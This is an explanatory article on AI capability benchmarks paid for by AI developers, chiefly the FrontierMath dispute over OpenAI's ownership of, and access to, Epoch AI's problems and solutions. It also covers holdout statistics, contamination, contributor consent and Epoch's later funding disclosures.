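# Capability Benchmarks Paid for by AI Companies, and the Safety Researchers Who Build Them

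## What a capability benchmark is, who pays for it, and where the conflict lies

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that measures what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, such as prove a theorem or repair a faulty program. Developers publish the scores when they release a model, journalists and investors compare them, and several provisions of the European Union's AI Act now rely on such tests. Some of the best-known benchmarks come from people or organisations also known for work on AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. These include FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems; Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level general examination; SWE-bench Verified, a coding test; and the time horizons of METR, a nonprofit that estimates how long a task an AI system can complete. Frontier developers,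 the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, often provided the money, data or access for this work. People dispute whether measurements made this way deserve trust, and whether researchers who worry about AI should make them at all.

### The parts of a benchmark

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies, adopts a common definition of a benchmark as a combination of test data and a performance metric, accepted by a research community as a shared way to compare models. In practice, a benchmark has four parts. The task is an input, such as a bug report and the program it concerns. The answer key may be a number, a letter, or a set of software checks that the repaired program must pass. The scoring rule turns the results into a figure, usually the share of tasks solved.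 The set-up in which the model runs includes the wording of the prompt, the number of attempts, the time limit and the tools.

The set-up matters most for agents, models that work over many steps, opening files and running commands through software called a scaffold. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents at the command line, has 89 tasks, and each agent attempts every task five times. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) found 101 agents on the test's leaderboard, running on 23 different scaffolds. A score therefore describes a model in a particular set-up, and whoever chooses the set-up has some control over the score. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites research by Mai and Liang, which found that developers frequently report scores from nonstandard prompting and that outside testers often get substantially lower ones.

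A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would create serious risk. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes it as a check on whether a model is nearing, or has passed, a threshold that unlocks severe harm. Testers can't let an amateur build a bioweapon to find out whether the model's help is enough, so they may use the same format as a benchmark and give the model a multiple-choice exam on synthesising a pathogen. They may also run an uplift trial, in which people attempt a difficult task with the model's help. A company puts a high mathematics score in its launch announcement, whereas a high score on pathogen synthesis is a reason to add safeguards. The boundary between the two kinds of test is blurry. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) counts cyber skills and AI research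 itself among the potentially dangerous capabilities, and a good coding benchmark measures something close to both.

Other benchmarks measure a safety property, meaning how a model behaves rather than how much it can do. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty. It first elicits what a model believes, then pressures the model to lie and checks whether its statement contradicts that belief. A model that is sincerely wrong is therefore scored as inaccurate but not dishonest. Larger models were more accurate on MASK but not more honest, which is some evidence that the test measures something other than general ability.

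### Holdout sets, contamination, hill-climbing and saturation

A holdout set consists of benchmark problems, or their solutions, that the makers withhold from developers so that someone can check scores independently. For example, a maker might publish 400 problems and withhold another 100.

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes benchmark problems or answers, which inflates the model's score. Eriksson and colleagues report that when Narayanan and Kapoor tested GPT-4 on programming-contest problems in 2023, it regularly solved easy problems posted before 5 September 2021 but none posted later.

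Hill-climbing means repeatedly scoring versions of a model on a test and keeping the changes that raise the score. A team might train twenty variants, run each on the same coding benchmark and continue with the best one. A developer can do this without leaked answers or training on the test problems, so a promise not to train on a benchmark does not rule it out. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes development on SWE-bench, the parent of SWE-bench Verified, as repeated adjustment guided by results, which is roughly hill-climbing.

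A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that SuperGLUE, a suite of language-understanding tasks, became saturated shortly after its release.

Keeping the questions secret is the obvious defence against contamination, but, as Wohnig and colleagues point out, it leaves a benchmark's owner in sole charge of access, updates and scoring, and outsiders cannot inspect the questions. Secrecy also does not guarantee that a score reflects what users get. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market of developers, testers, funders and customers, with language models playing some of the roles. In the simulation, private holdouts narrowed the gap between scores and user satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. This is only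 a simulation, and the researchers offer it as a source of hypotheses.

### Why hard tests are expensive, and who pays

Each time a benchmark saturates, someone has to write harder questions, and fewer people can write them. A problem that defeats the best models usually needs one specialist to write it and another to confirm that the answer is correct and that no shortcut gives it away. If the reviewers miss errors in the answer key, correct answers are marked wrong. The specialists are paid before anyone tests a model on the questions.

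Running the test costs money too. On one public leaderboard, *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* found a median cost of $163 for a single run of SWE-bench Verified, with individual tasks costing from $0.08 to $32 depending on the model and scaffold. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts one pass over SWE-bench Multimodal, a related test, at more than $2,200 for the costliest model it lists. Comparing a dozen models, with repeats, multiplies those figures. *The Price of Progress* (2025) concludes that such costs are pricing out independent and academic testers, and that private firms with capital, such as Artificial Analysis, have emerged in response. That probably isn't true of all benchmarks. Iterate.ai, a software vendor, measured eleven systems for *IBIB* (2026), its benchmark of business AI, at a total computing cost of $245.99. The problem mainly affects benchmarks that use long agent tasks or questions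 only experts can write, which include most of those people now cite as evidence of frontier progress.

To a large developer these are small sums. Companies have reportedly spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a top score on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as Wohnig and colleagues note. A developer that wants to support a benchmark can do it in several ways:

- It can commission the benchmark, paying for the authors and reviewers. A data access agreement then sets out who owns the problems and who may see, use or share them.
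- It can pay a third-party evaluator, an organisation outside the company, to test its models.
- It can give the evaluator free access to a model, or credits to run it.
- It can employ the authors, so that the benchmark is company work from the start.
- It can buy something else from the same organisation, such as training data or consulting. No money goes to the benchmark, but its maker has a customer to keep.

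Reviews of the field find commercial influence well beyond individual contracts. Eriksson and colleagues report that many benchmarks originate in industry and favour tasks with a high economic reward over goals such as ethics and safety. They also find that companies use capability scores as marketing, and that researchers have little incentive to discuss a test's weaknesses at length when publication depends on presenting a new model. Their review is good evidence that these complaints recur across disciplines, but it can't show how common the problems are, because they deliberately collected papers mainly about the faults of benchmarks.

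The documented cases are fewer and more specific. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives two: OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, and Meta's entry on LM Arena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 Maverick that was tuned for conversational style and differed substantially from the one it released to the public. Wohnig and colleagues also list collusion between benchmark makers and model makers as a risk, but give no proven instance. They too have a stake in the diagnosis, because they are promoting their own evaluation system, PeerBench, which is meant to run alongside open benchmarks.

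### Conflict of interest as a condition

The standard definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines it as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement about a primary one. For a benchmark maker, the primary interest is an accurate measurement. The secondary interest might be income or a good relationship with a developer, and there is usually nothing wrong with wanting either. The Academies call a conflict of interest "a judgment about the situation and not about the professional", and it exists whether or not anybody gives way to it.

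People with a conflict of interest often reply that others should judge them by their actual decisions. The National Academies answer that outsiders can rarely establish motives, that few readers are competent to check the work, and that many professional decisions are close calls. The last point applies well to benchmarks, because an honest maker could go either way on which disputed problems to drop, how many attempts to allow and when to publish.

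The conflicts that matter for capability benchmarks are of four kinds, and one organisation can have several at once.

The developer pays for the benchmark or the testing, or buys other services from the tester. The pressure comes more from the next contract, which an unwelcome result might endanger, than from money already received.

**Equity.** The tester owns shares in the developer, or options on them. The *Position statement on the role of healthcare professionals, patient organizations and industry*, written for European medical networks, treats shareholding as a great risk because a favourable trial result may directly benefit the person running the trial. The same reasoning applies to a researcher who holds stock in an AI company and publishes a score that makes its model look strong. Unlike a fixed fee, shares change in value with the company's fortunes.

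**Dependence on access.** An evaluator that takes no money may still need the developer's permission to do its work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) draws on Meredith Whittaker's argument that researchers who rely on industry infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that could lose them future access, even when nobody censors them. The paper treats a philanthropic grant as giving the evaluator control of its resources while the grant lasts, and credits from a provider as giving only partial control, because the provider can withdraw them. Among the twelve African evaluation projects it studied, those that designed their own tests but relied on infrastructure controlled by others were at most partly independent. These projects were not paid tests of frontier models, so the finding applies here only by analogy, but an evaluator that needs access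 to a model before its release is in much the same position.

A conflict can arise when the person who builds a benchmark also has a job, an advisory post or a business that the results could affect. Everyone who wrote *IBIB* works for Iterate.ai, which sells AI systems and whose benchmark ranks its competitors' products. Iterate.ai funded the study itself, so no developer's money was involved, but the paper still declares the conflict. It also concedes that readers cannot check a private set of questions, which limits what the declaration can achieve.

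Sources disagree on whether beliefs belong on this list. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) counts political and ideological conflicts alongside financial ones and considers them harder to identify and contain. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* distinguishes interests from conflicts and treats training, curiosity and commitment to a subject as part of being a researcher. This narrower view seems more useful here. If a belief about AI risk were itself a conflict of interest, every safety researcher and every sceptic would have one, and the term would no longer help to distinguish a funded benchmark from an unfunded one.

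Such conflicts are common in AI research, and authors have seldom declared them. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 58,687 papers on language processing and found that 27.65% had at least one author with a company affiliation. The share rose to more than a third in 2024. The study treats any such affiliation as a conflict by definition, without suggesting that anyone acted on it. Its count misses academics who take company money but list only a university. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (Hagendorff and Meding, 2020) looked for these academics in 10,772 papers from three leading conferences. Roughly 15% to 20% of the papers with only academic affiliations acknowledged a company for funding or other help, but only three of all the papers examined included an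 explicit conflict-of-interest statement.

### Two questions for every case

The first question about any of these benchmarks is whether its results can be trusted, given who paid for it and who held the data. That depends not only on the conflict of interest but also on whether the AI developer had the answers, whether a holdout set existed, who ran the models, and whether the benchmark's maker was free to publish a bad result. Branford and Kraft write that the arrangement behind FrontierMath "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation", but a funding relationship alone cannot establish that.

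The other question is whether making the benchmark serves or harms its authors' safety aims. There is a good case that it serves them. Regulators cannot observe a model's capabilities directly, as Dave and colleagues point out, and developers have tied release decisions to capability thresholds that somebody has to measure. But Dave and colleagues also observe that lasting benchmarks define what counts as progress and give later research a roadmap. A safety researcher who accepts both points has a problem that disclosure cannot fix. The National Academies would call it a conflict of obligation, in which two legitimate duties require different actions and neither is secondary.

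Whether a benchmark's score is trustworthy and whether the benchmark does good are separate questions. Suppose a university group builds a test of whether AI agents can run machine-learning experiments unaided. A charity pays for it, no developer sees the problems, and the group correctly reports that the best model completes 10% of the tasks. Three companies then notice that their models are weak at something valuable and write their own practice tasks in the same style. A year later the best score is 60%. The scores were trustworthy throughout, but the test may have hastened the development that the group was worried about. The reverse could happen with a test of honesty. If a developer paid for the test and held all the answers, the score it published would deserve little confidence, but its work to raise that score might still make its model more honest.

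## FrontierMath: the benchmark OpenAI commissioned from Epoch AI

FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems whose answers a computer can grade. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, built it in 2024 with the help of professional mathematicians. OpenAI paid for the work, owned the problems and had most of the solutions. The public learned about the funding on the day OpenAI announced a record score on the test, and about the ownership a month later.

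A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a model may reason at length and run Python code before it submits a short program that returns its answer, often a single whole number. The score depends only on the answer, which earns one point if correct and none otherwise. This makes scoring easy and objective, but a few hundred short answers in a model's training data would be enough to invalidate its score.

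### From a pilot to a public dispute

Nat Friedman, a technology investor and former chief executive of GitHub, paid for a pilot of the benchmark, according to a footnote in Epoch AI's January 2025 statement, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Epoch then approached several possible funders for the full project. OpenAI agreed to provide money and technical expertise, and commissioned 300 problems.

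Scientific American reports that Epoch hired Elliot Glazer, a recent mathematics PhD, in September 2024 to work on the benchmark. He became its lead mathematician. He and his colleagues collected problems ranging from undergraduate to research level, so a model could score well above zero without solving any research-level problems.

Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had written problems for it, and the best available models solved no more than 2% of them. Epoch described the problems as new and unpublished, which was supposed to rule out contamination. The accompanying paper named no sponsor. Before the announcement, Epoch had asked OpenAI for permission to name it, but OpenAI gave permission only in December.

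On 20 December OpenAI presented o3, a new reasoning model, and reported that the model had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath. The same day Epoch released the fifth version of its paper, with a footnote thanking OpenAI "for their support in creating the benchmark", as The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* recounts. The footnote did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems or had the solutions.

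Those facts came out in January 2025, after an Epoch contractor using the name "meemi" complained on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers. Meemi said that most of the mathematicians had expected their problems to stay private and only Epoch to use them, and that they had heard nothing about OpenAI, even after the o3 announcement. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied that Epoch had made a mistake and should have pushed harder for the right to be open with its contributors. He confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions. Epoch published a fuller clarification within about a week.

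The press covered the story at once. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’*, quotes Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about human-level AI, who accused OpenAI of staging the o3 presentation to look closer to human-level AI than it was. Other critics were more concerned about the mathematicians who had contributed to the test, or about what OpenAI could do with a private copy of it. These complaints are separate, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others. Someone could fully accept OpenAI's defence of its score and still think that Epoch had wronged the mathematicians.

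### What the contract gave each side

Outsiders know the data access agreement from Epoch's description. The agreement's terms for the main body of problems differ from those for the holdout set, which Epoch was still finishing in January 2025.

| | Main set, about 250 problems | Holdout set, 50 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Who has the problem statements | Epoch and OpenAI | Epoch and OpenAI |
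| Who has the solutions | Epoch and OpenAI | Epoch only |
| May Epoch test any company's model and publish the score? | Yes | Yes |
| May Epoch show the material to anyone else? | Only with OpenAI's written permission | Only with OpenAI's written permission |

Epoch AI called OpenAI's ownership typical of commissioned work. That is a fair description of such contracts in general, but few readers of the November paper would have guessed that OpenAI had commissioned the benchmark.

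The right to publish matters most for whether anyone should trust the scores, because Epoch could report a bad result for OpenAI, or a good one for Google, without approval. The ban on sharing was less welcome, because it meant that no other developer could hold the problems on the same terms as OpenAI, and an outside mathematician would have needed OpenAI's consent to audit the answer key.

The agreement also required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before publicly disclosing the company's involvement, so OpenAI decided when readers would learn of the conflict of interest. They learned of it on the day OpenAI announced a record score.

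The promise about training was weaker than the rest. Besiroglu said that Epoch and OpenAI had a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not use the materials in model training, and Epoch did not list this promise among the contract terms in its clarification. A verbal promise is hard to enforce against someone who doesn't intend to keep it, but a written one would have been hard to police too, since Epoch could not inspect OpenAI's training data. The promise as Besiroglu reported it also left OpenAI free to test its models on the problems repeatedly and keep whatever changes raised their scores.

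The final numbers differ slightly from the plan. Epoch made ten of the 300 problems public. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that by 2026, OpenAI had the statements of all 290 private problems and the solutions to 237 of them, while only Epoch had the other 53 solutions.

### Where the accounts differ

Besiroglu first said that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier. Epoch then wrote in its clarification that the agreement had not stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company sponsored the work.

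The two statements can both be true. The contract may have forbidden Epoch to name OpenAI while allowing it to mention an unnamed company, and Besiroglu said that Epoch had told some mathematicians it had funding from a lab without saying which. But he attributed most of the responsibility to the contract, whereas the later clarification attributed much of it to Epoch. The clarification deserves more weight, because Epoch had presumably reread its contract by then and organisations seldom invent facts that make them look worse. The contract also doesn't explain why, by meemi's account, Epoch still had not written to its contributors in the weeks after 20 December, when OpenAI's support was already public.

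The statements about the holdout set are harder to reconcile. Besiroglu wrote, in the present tense, of a set "unseen-by-OpenAI" that "enables us to independently verify model capabilities". By 19 January Glazer had pointed out that the set did not yet exist, as noted by bruce, an Effective Altruism Forum user who compiled the statements from each side. Glazer said he believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on the holdout set it was developing. The clarification later confirmed that the set had been unfinished in January. It added that OpenAI would receive the holdout questions without the answers, which neither man had mentioned.

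This mattered because Besiroglu offered the holdout as the reason outsiders could trust FrontierMath despite OpenAI's access, but at the time nobody could have used it to check anything. When OpenAI announced its 25.2% score in December, the only protections were the verbal promise and OpenAI's own interest in an honest test.

Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, defended the company, saying it had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all" and had not trained on anything derived from the benchmark or aimed at it. He said OpenAI had downloaded the problems for evaluation long after it froze the training data, and its staff had looked at o3's results only after choosing which version of the model to announce.

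McAleese was an interested party and outsiders cannot check his account, but the dates are consistent with it. The version of FrontierMath that OpenAI used for its evaluations is dated 26 November 2024, less than four weeks before the announcement, and the effort to collect problems had begun only that autumn. OpenAI could have received earlier batches, but it still had little time to build a training programme around the benchmark.

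### The score of 25% and Epoch's own test

OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025. Epoch tested the released model on the 290 private problems and published its results on 18 April, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. The model solved about 10%. *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* (Gülen, 2025) reported this as a lower score than OpenAI had implied in December, as did much of the coverage.

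Chance cannot explain the 15-point gap. OpenAI's December figure came from 180 problems and Epoch's from 290, and with samples of that size the gap is about four times the standard error, so something about the test or the model had changed. Epoch and others offered several explanations, which can all be partly right.

Epoch AI suggested that the change from the 180-problem version to the 290-problem version might have lowered the score. A model that solved 25% of the 180 problems solved about 45. If the larger set included all 180, the same model would have scored about 15.5% on it even if it had failed all 110 additions, so a result near 10% must have some other cause as well.

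Epoch said that OpenAI might also have used a more powerful internal scaffold or more test-time compute, the computing done while the model works on a problem. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, had credited "aggressive test-time compute" when he announced the figure, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, a republished TechCrunch report. Epoch's own limit was lower before November 2025, when it allowed models ten times as many tokens (the word fragments in which they read and write) because they kept reaching the limit. The new limit was a million tokens per problem, which implies a previous limit of about 100,000.

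The model had also changed between December and April. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI puzzles, tested both the preview and the released version of o3. It described the released o3 as a different model, tuned for chat and product use, and said that every version on sale used less computing than the preview. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the released model did significantly worse than the preview on ARC-AGI. This is the most useful corroboration available, because it comes from another organisation and from a benchmark where access to FrontierMath's answers could not have helped. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI likewise said that the company had optimised the released o3 for speed and everyday use, and that its benchmark results might differ as a result.

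OpenAI's o3-mini, a smaller model, shows a similar pattern. OpenAI reported a score of 32% with its own set-up, a figure that *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* discusses, while Epoch measured 11%. Commenting on the discrepancy, Glazer noted that OpenAI's announcements of both models gave one score of about 10% or less and another of 25% or more. He did not know what the higher scores meant, but said they might reflect a very large amount of computing power, better tools or majority voting, in which a model attempts a problem many times and submits its most common answer. He was fairly sure that the public could not get such performance from either model.

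Epoch's result for the released o3 agrees with the lower of the two scores that OpenAI published in December, which makes the charge of fabrication hard to sustain. But Marcus is partly right, because people remembered the higher score, which came from a system that OpenAI never sold, in a configuration that it did not fully explain. The scores are not enough to establish whether anyone intended the presentation to mislead.

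Epoch's test also provides some evidence against contamination. OpenAI had the solutions to most of the 290 problems by then, and a model that had memorised them should have scored far above 10% with any scaffold, since recalling an answer takes very little computing. The released o3 was not the December model, so this does not rule out contamination in the December score. But if the answers had been in the training data for both models, the released o3 would probably have shown some sign of it in April.

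Epoch published this figure about its funder while working on a further OpenAI commission to extend the benchmark with harder problems. An organisation afraid of losing its customer could have waited or reported the number without a comparison. One instance can't rule out that Epoch handled other results differently, but it is direct evidence that its right to publish was real.

### What a holdout of 50 problems can detect

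The holdout was meant to test whether an OpenAI model would do better on the problems whose solutions the company had, which the April test could address only indirectly. Comparing the model's scores on the main set and the holdout should expose leaked answers, but 50 problems is a small sample.

Suppose that a model has a true success rate p on problems of this kind, and that someone tests it on n of them. The standard error, which measures how far the observed score typically strays from the true rate by luck, is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. At a true rate of 25%:

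- On 250 problems the standard error is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 250), or about 2.7 percentage points.
- On 50 problems it is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 50), or about 6.1 points.
- For the difference between the two scores it is √(2.7² + 6.1²), or about 6.7 points.

By convention, a difference is statistically significant at the 95% level when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which here is about 13 points. A model that scored 25% on the main set would be expected to solve 12 or 13 of the 50 holdout problems. It would have to solve six or fewer, about 12%, before anyone could be confident that something was wrong.

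The comparison would probably reveal a large leak but miss most subtler distortions. If o3's true score had been 10% and leaked answers had raised it to 25% on the main set, the comparison would have shown a significant gap about two times in three. With only a five-point advantage on the main set, it would have done so about one time in ten. Hill-climbing could produce an advantage of about that size without any leak. If a developer scored twenty equally good versions of a model on the 250 problems and kept the best, luck alone could raise the top score by up to five points, though the gain would be somewhat smaller in practice because related models tend to fail on the same problems.

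Enlarging the holdout to half of the 300 problems would have reduced the detectable gap only from 13 points to about 10. The main constraint was the total number of problems, which depended on the cost of writing them.

All of this assumes that the main set and the holdout are equally hard. Epoch was still finalising the 50 holdout problems in January 2025, after OpenAI already had many of the others, so the two sets may differ in subject or difficulty. Drawing the 50 at random from a finished collection would have made the sets equally hard on average. A harder holdout would make it look as if a model had benefited from a leak when it had not, while an easier one could hide a real leak.

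Later results show that this is a practical worry. On Tier 4, a small set of harder problems that OpenAI commissioned afterwards, GPT-5.2 Pro solved five of the 28 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and ten of the 20 that Epoch had held out. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* correctly concludes that there was no evidence of over-fitting. Leaked answers would have raised the score on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had. But if the two sets were equally hard, a gap that large would arise by luck only about 3% of the time (by Fisher's exact test), so the held-out problems were probably easier.

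On the original 290 problems, Epoch AI found that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of those whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the 53 whose solutions were held out. A leak would produce a gap in this direction, but Epoch reported that the difference was not statistically significant. With so few held-out problems and scores near 50%, the gap would have to be about 15 points to be significant. The result rules out massive leakage into GPT-5.4 Pro but is compatible with a modest advantage or none.

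A better check would use other companies' models. If a Google model, whose makers never had the solutions, showed the same ten-point gap, that would mean the main set is easier. If the gap appeared only in OpenAI's models, a difference in difficulty could not explain it. Epoch already runs everyone's models on both sets, so it could make this comparison without writing new problems, and it could pool results from many models to reduce noise.

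Even a perfect comparison would detect only an advantage from leaked solutions. OpenAI has the statements of the holdout problems, so it could in principle hire mathematicians to solve them, or write practice problems on the same topics. Either would raise scores on both sets. There is no evidence that OpenAI did so.

The answer key also contained errors. In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected version of the benchmark after finding errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. It corrected 123 problems in the original collection and removed five. All the scores from 2024 and 2025, including OpenAI's 25.2% and Epoch's 10%, come from the uncorrected version. They may therefore be too low, by an amount that depends on which problems the models had solved. These errors made FrontierMath a less reliable measure than anything OpenAI has been shown to have done.

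Errors in the old answer key also provide a way to test for leaks without a holdout. If a model confidently returned the same wrong answers, that would be reason to suspect a leak, unless a solver might make the same mistakes independently.

The complaint that OpenAI inflated its score by training on the answers is weak. The timing, McAleese's account and the April test all count against it, though none is conclusive. There is a stronger case that the headline figure made the product look better than it was. The December score is also still only OpenAI's own, because Epoch AI had no part in running that evaluation and later tested a different model.

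### What the mathematicians agreed to

The case about consent can be made without statistics. The mathematicians signed confidentiality agreements covering the problems they wrote, and they had to keep their solutions away from anything that might end up in a training set. According to The Decoder, most believed that their work would stay private and that only Epoch would use it. In fact, OpenAI, whose models the benchmark was meant to test along with those of other companies, owned the problems and had most of the solutions.

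This would have mattered to some of the mathematicians. One might be happy to help a research institute warn the public about what AI can do, but unwilling to do piecework for a company that builds it. Another might have asked for a higher fee from OpenAI than from a nonprofit. A third might not have cared. Nobody can now say how many would have refused, because Epoch did not tell them while they could still have acted on it.

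Many of FrontierMath's contributors did not know that there was a client, and the public description of an independent benchmark gave them no reason to ask. In defence of the arrangement, the contributors were adults doing short, paid tasks, and the problems went to a company that wanted to measure its models, which is what the contributors had been told the problems were for. Market-research firms and law firms also often work for clients they do not name, and the people they hire accept this, though those people generally know that a client exists.

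Epoch admits it could have told contributors that an AI company sponsored the work. That would have alerted them to a commercial interest and let them ask questions or decline. But they still would not have known that the sponsor would own their problems and receive the solutions, which matters more to someone deciding whether to take part. To obtain properly informed consent, Epoch needed a different contract, or at least permission to describe the one it had. Besiroglu came close to saying this when he wrote that Epoch should have pushed harder for transparency from the start.

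This is the best-supported complaint against Epoch, because Epoch conceded the facts. It began contacting the contributors individually, and promised that anyone asked to contribute in future could see information about industry funding and data access before taking part. That is the right remedy for later projects, but it could not give the original contributors back the choice, because OpenAI already had their solutions and Epoch could not withdraw them.

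Even if OpenAI only ever used the problems for an honest test, the mathematicians were harmed because the arrangement was not the one they had agreed to. The holdout was a safeguard for readers of the scores, so it did not answer the mathematicians' complaint.

### A private copy of a public test

Marcus asked OpenAI to explain how far its access had given it a competitive advantage. The contract gave it the opportunity to gain one. OpenAI could score an unfinished model on about 250 problems as often as it liked, without telling anyone, then see which problems the model had failed and read how an expert had solved them. Google and Anthropic depended on Epoch to run their models and learned only a total score. Frequent private scoring helps a developer more than a single published result because it can guide decisions while the model is still in development.

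It is less clear how much the opportunity was worth. OpenAI or any of its rivals could have paid a group of mathematicians to write 300 hard problems, with no public benchmark attached, so FrontierMath gave OpenAI little practice material that it could not have bought elsewhere. But no other purchase would have given it advance sight of the test that journalists and investors would use to compare it with its competitors. Even if it never trained on a single problem, OpenAI would know which branches of mathematics the test favoured and how its next model was likely to score, and could time its announcements accordingly.

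McAleese's statement is evidence that OpenAI did not exploit this position for o1 or o3, but it does not cover later models, and OpenAI kept its copy throughout. The verbal promise concerned training, so it does not rule out other uses of the problems with those models. It is fair to conclude that the contract created an unequal arrangement and that Epoch and OpenAI concealed it until OpenAI had announced a record score. Nobody has shown how much OpenAI gained from it.

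Epoch argues that the arrangement benefited the public because the money paid for a benchmark harder than any that existed, which Epoch could use to test every company's models and publish the results. In early 2025, Epoch AI's *Our funding* described the organisation as neutral on whether advancing AI would be good for the world and acknowledged that many of its projects, including the partnership with OpenAI, might advance the technology. It said Epoch chose projects because their main purpose was to improve public understanding.

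That position is coherent, and it answers anyone who assumed that Epoch was strictly a safety organisation. The assumption was natural, because much of Epoch's earlier funding came from Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder concerned about AI risk. But the position is less useful as a defence of these particular terms. Epoch could have informed the public by testing models and publishing the scores, without giving OpenAI the solutions or withholding them from other developers. It could have asked to keep the answers and run the tests itself, with OpenAI paying for the service. OpenAI might have refused, and the benchmark might then have been smaller or later. Epoch has not said whether it made such an offer, so outsiders cannot tell whether FrontierMath depended on exclusive access or whether nobody objected to the term.

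## Epoch AI after FrontierMath: later contracts, disclosure and the founding of Mechanize

After the January 2025 dispute, Epoch AI kept working for AI developers but changed its terms. In *What is Epoch?* (2025), published that June, its director, Jaime Sevilla, said Epoch would keep ownership of future benchmarks, offer every AI company access on equal terms, and name the funders when it released a test. Sevilla conceded that OpenAI's sole access had reduced confidence in its FrontierMath scores. Epoch's later contracts show how far it has kept these promises and what it might have asked for in 2024. Tamay Besiroglu, who had responded on Epoch's behalf during the dispute, had already left to found Mechanize, a company that makes training data for automating work.

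### Who pays Epoch

Epoch now publishes a list of its donors and clients, *Funders*, which gives an amount for almost every donation of $70,000 or more. The largest is a grant of $22,732,096 in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, the charitable funder formerly known as Open Philanthropy. Coefficient's nine listed grants since 2022 come to $47.8 million, about 96% of the money from donations with a stated amount. Most of the rest came from individuals and smaller funds, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who pays for work on AI risk.

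Epoch's list of clients does not include the amounts they paid. OpenAI appears three times, for the development of FrontierMath, an audit of its data in 2026, and software that checks answers to a newer benchmark. Google DeepMind paid for a joint report, evaluations of its models, and a test of a mathematics system. xAI commissioned model evaluations in 2025, Anthropic commissioned a small benchmark pilot in 2024, and METR commissioned a software engineering benchmark in 2025. Epoch says it may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000.

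The missing sums can be estimated very roughly. Epoch AI (2026) says it raised $10.3 million from donors and collaborators in 2025, 40% more than in 2024, which implies about $17.7 million over the two years. The listed grants for those years total about $14.2 million. The remaining $3.5 million, a fifth of the total, includes all client fees, small donations and a Schmidt Sciences grant with no stated amount. This estimate assumes that Epoch counted client fees as money raised and counted each grant in full when it was awarded. If so, OpenAI supplied at most a fifth of Epoch's money in the period that covers most of the FrontierMath work. It would have been an important customer, but Epoch could probably have survived without it.

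Epoch can now afford to turn down a developer's terms. It spent $5 million in 2025, so the October 2026 grant alone would cover more than four years at that rate, although the organisation is growing.

The list still doesn't show how much any one developer matters to Epoch, because a $35,000 consultation and a $2 million commission would each get a single line. It also omits who owns a project's results and whether the client could delay publication. It covers only money, so it leaves out early access to models, which can create dependence without payment. In June 2025 Sevilla was still undecided about testing models before release, because he worried that confidentiality agreements would stop Epoch from sharing what it learned. Epoch has since done prerelease testing of GPT-5.4 and, later, GPT-6 Astra.

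### Tier 4 and the corrected answer key

The main projects since the dispute differ in who paid, who holds the problems and what Epoch disclosed.

| Project | Who paid | Who holds the material | What the tested company cannot see | What Epoch disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | OpenAI | OpenAI has 28 private problems with solutions; Epoch alone has 20 | OpenAI: the 20 held-out problems and their solutions | The commission, months before release |
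| Data audit, 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI keeps exclusive access to part of the benchmark | OpenAI: the rest of the private problems | The audit, in the list of clients |
| Open Problems | Schmidt Sciences, for the pilot | Epoch owns it and sells the checking software | Nothing that exists, since nobody has the solutions | The grant, and OpenAI's purchase of the software |
| Erdős set | Announcement names no sponsor | Public | Nothing | OpenAI's model was a pre-release version |
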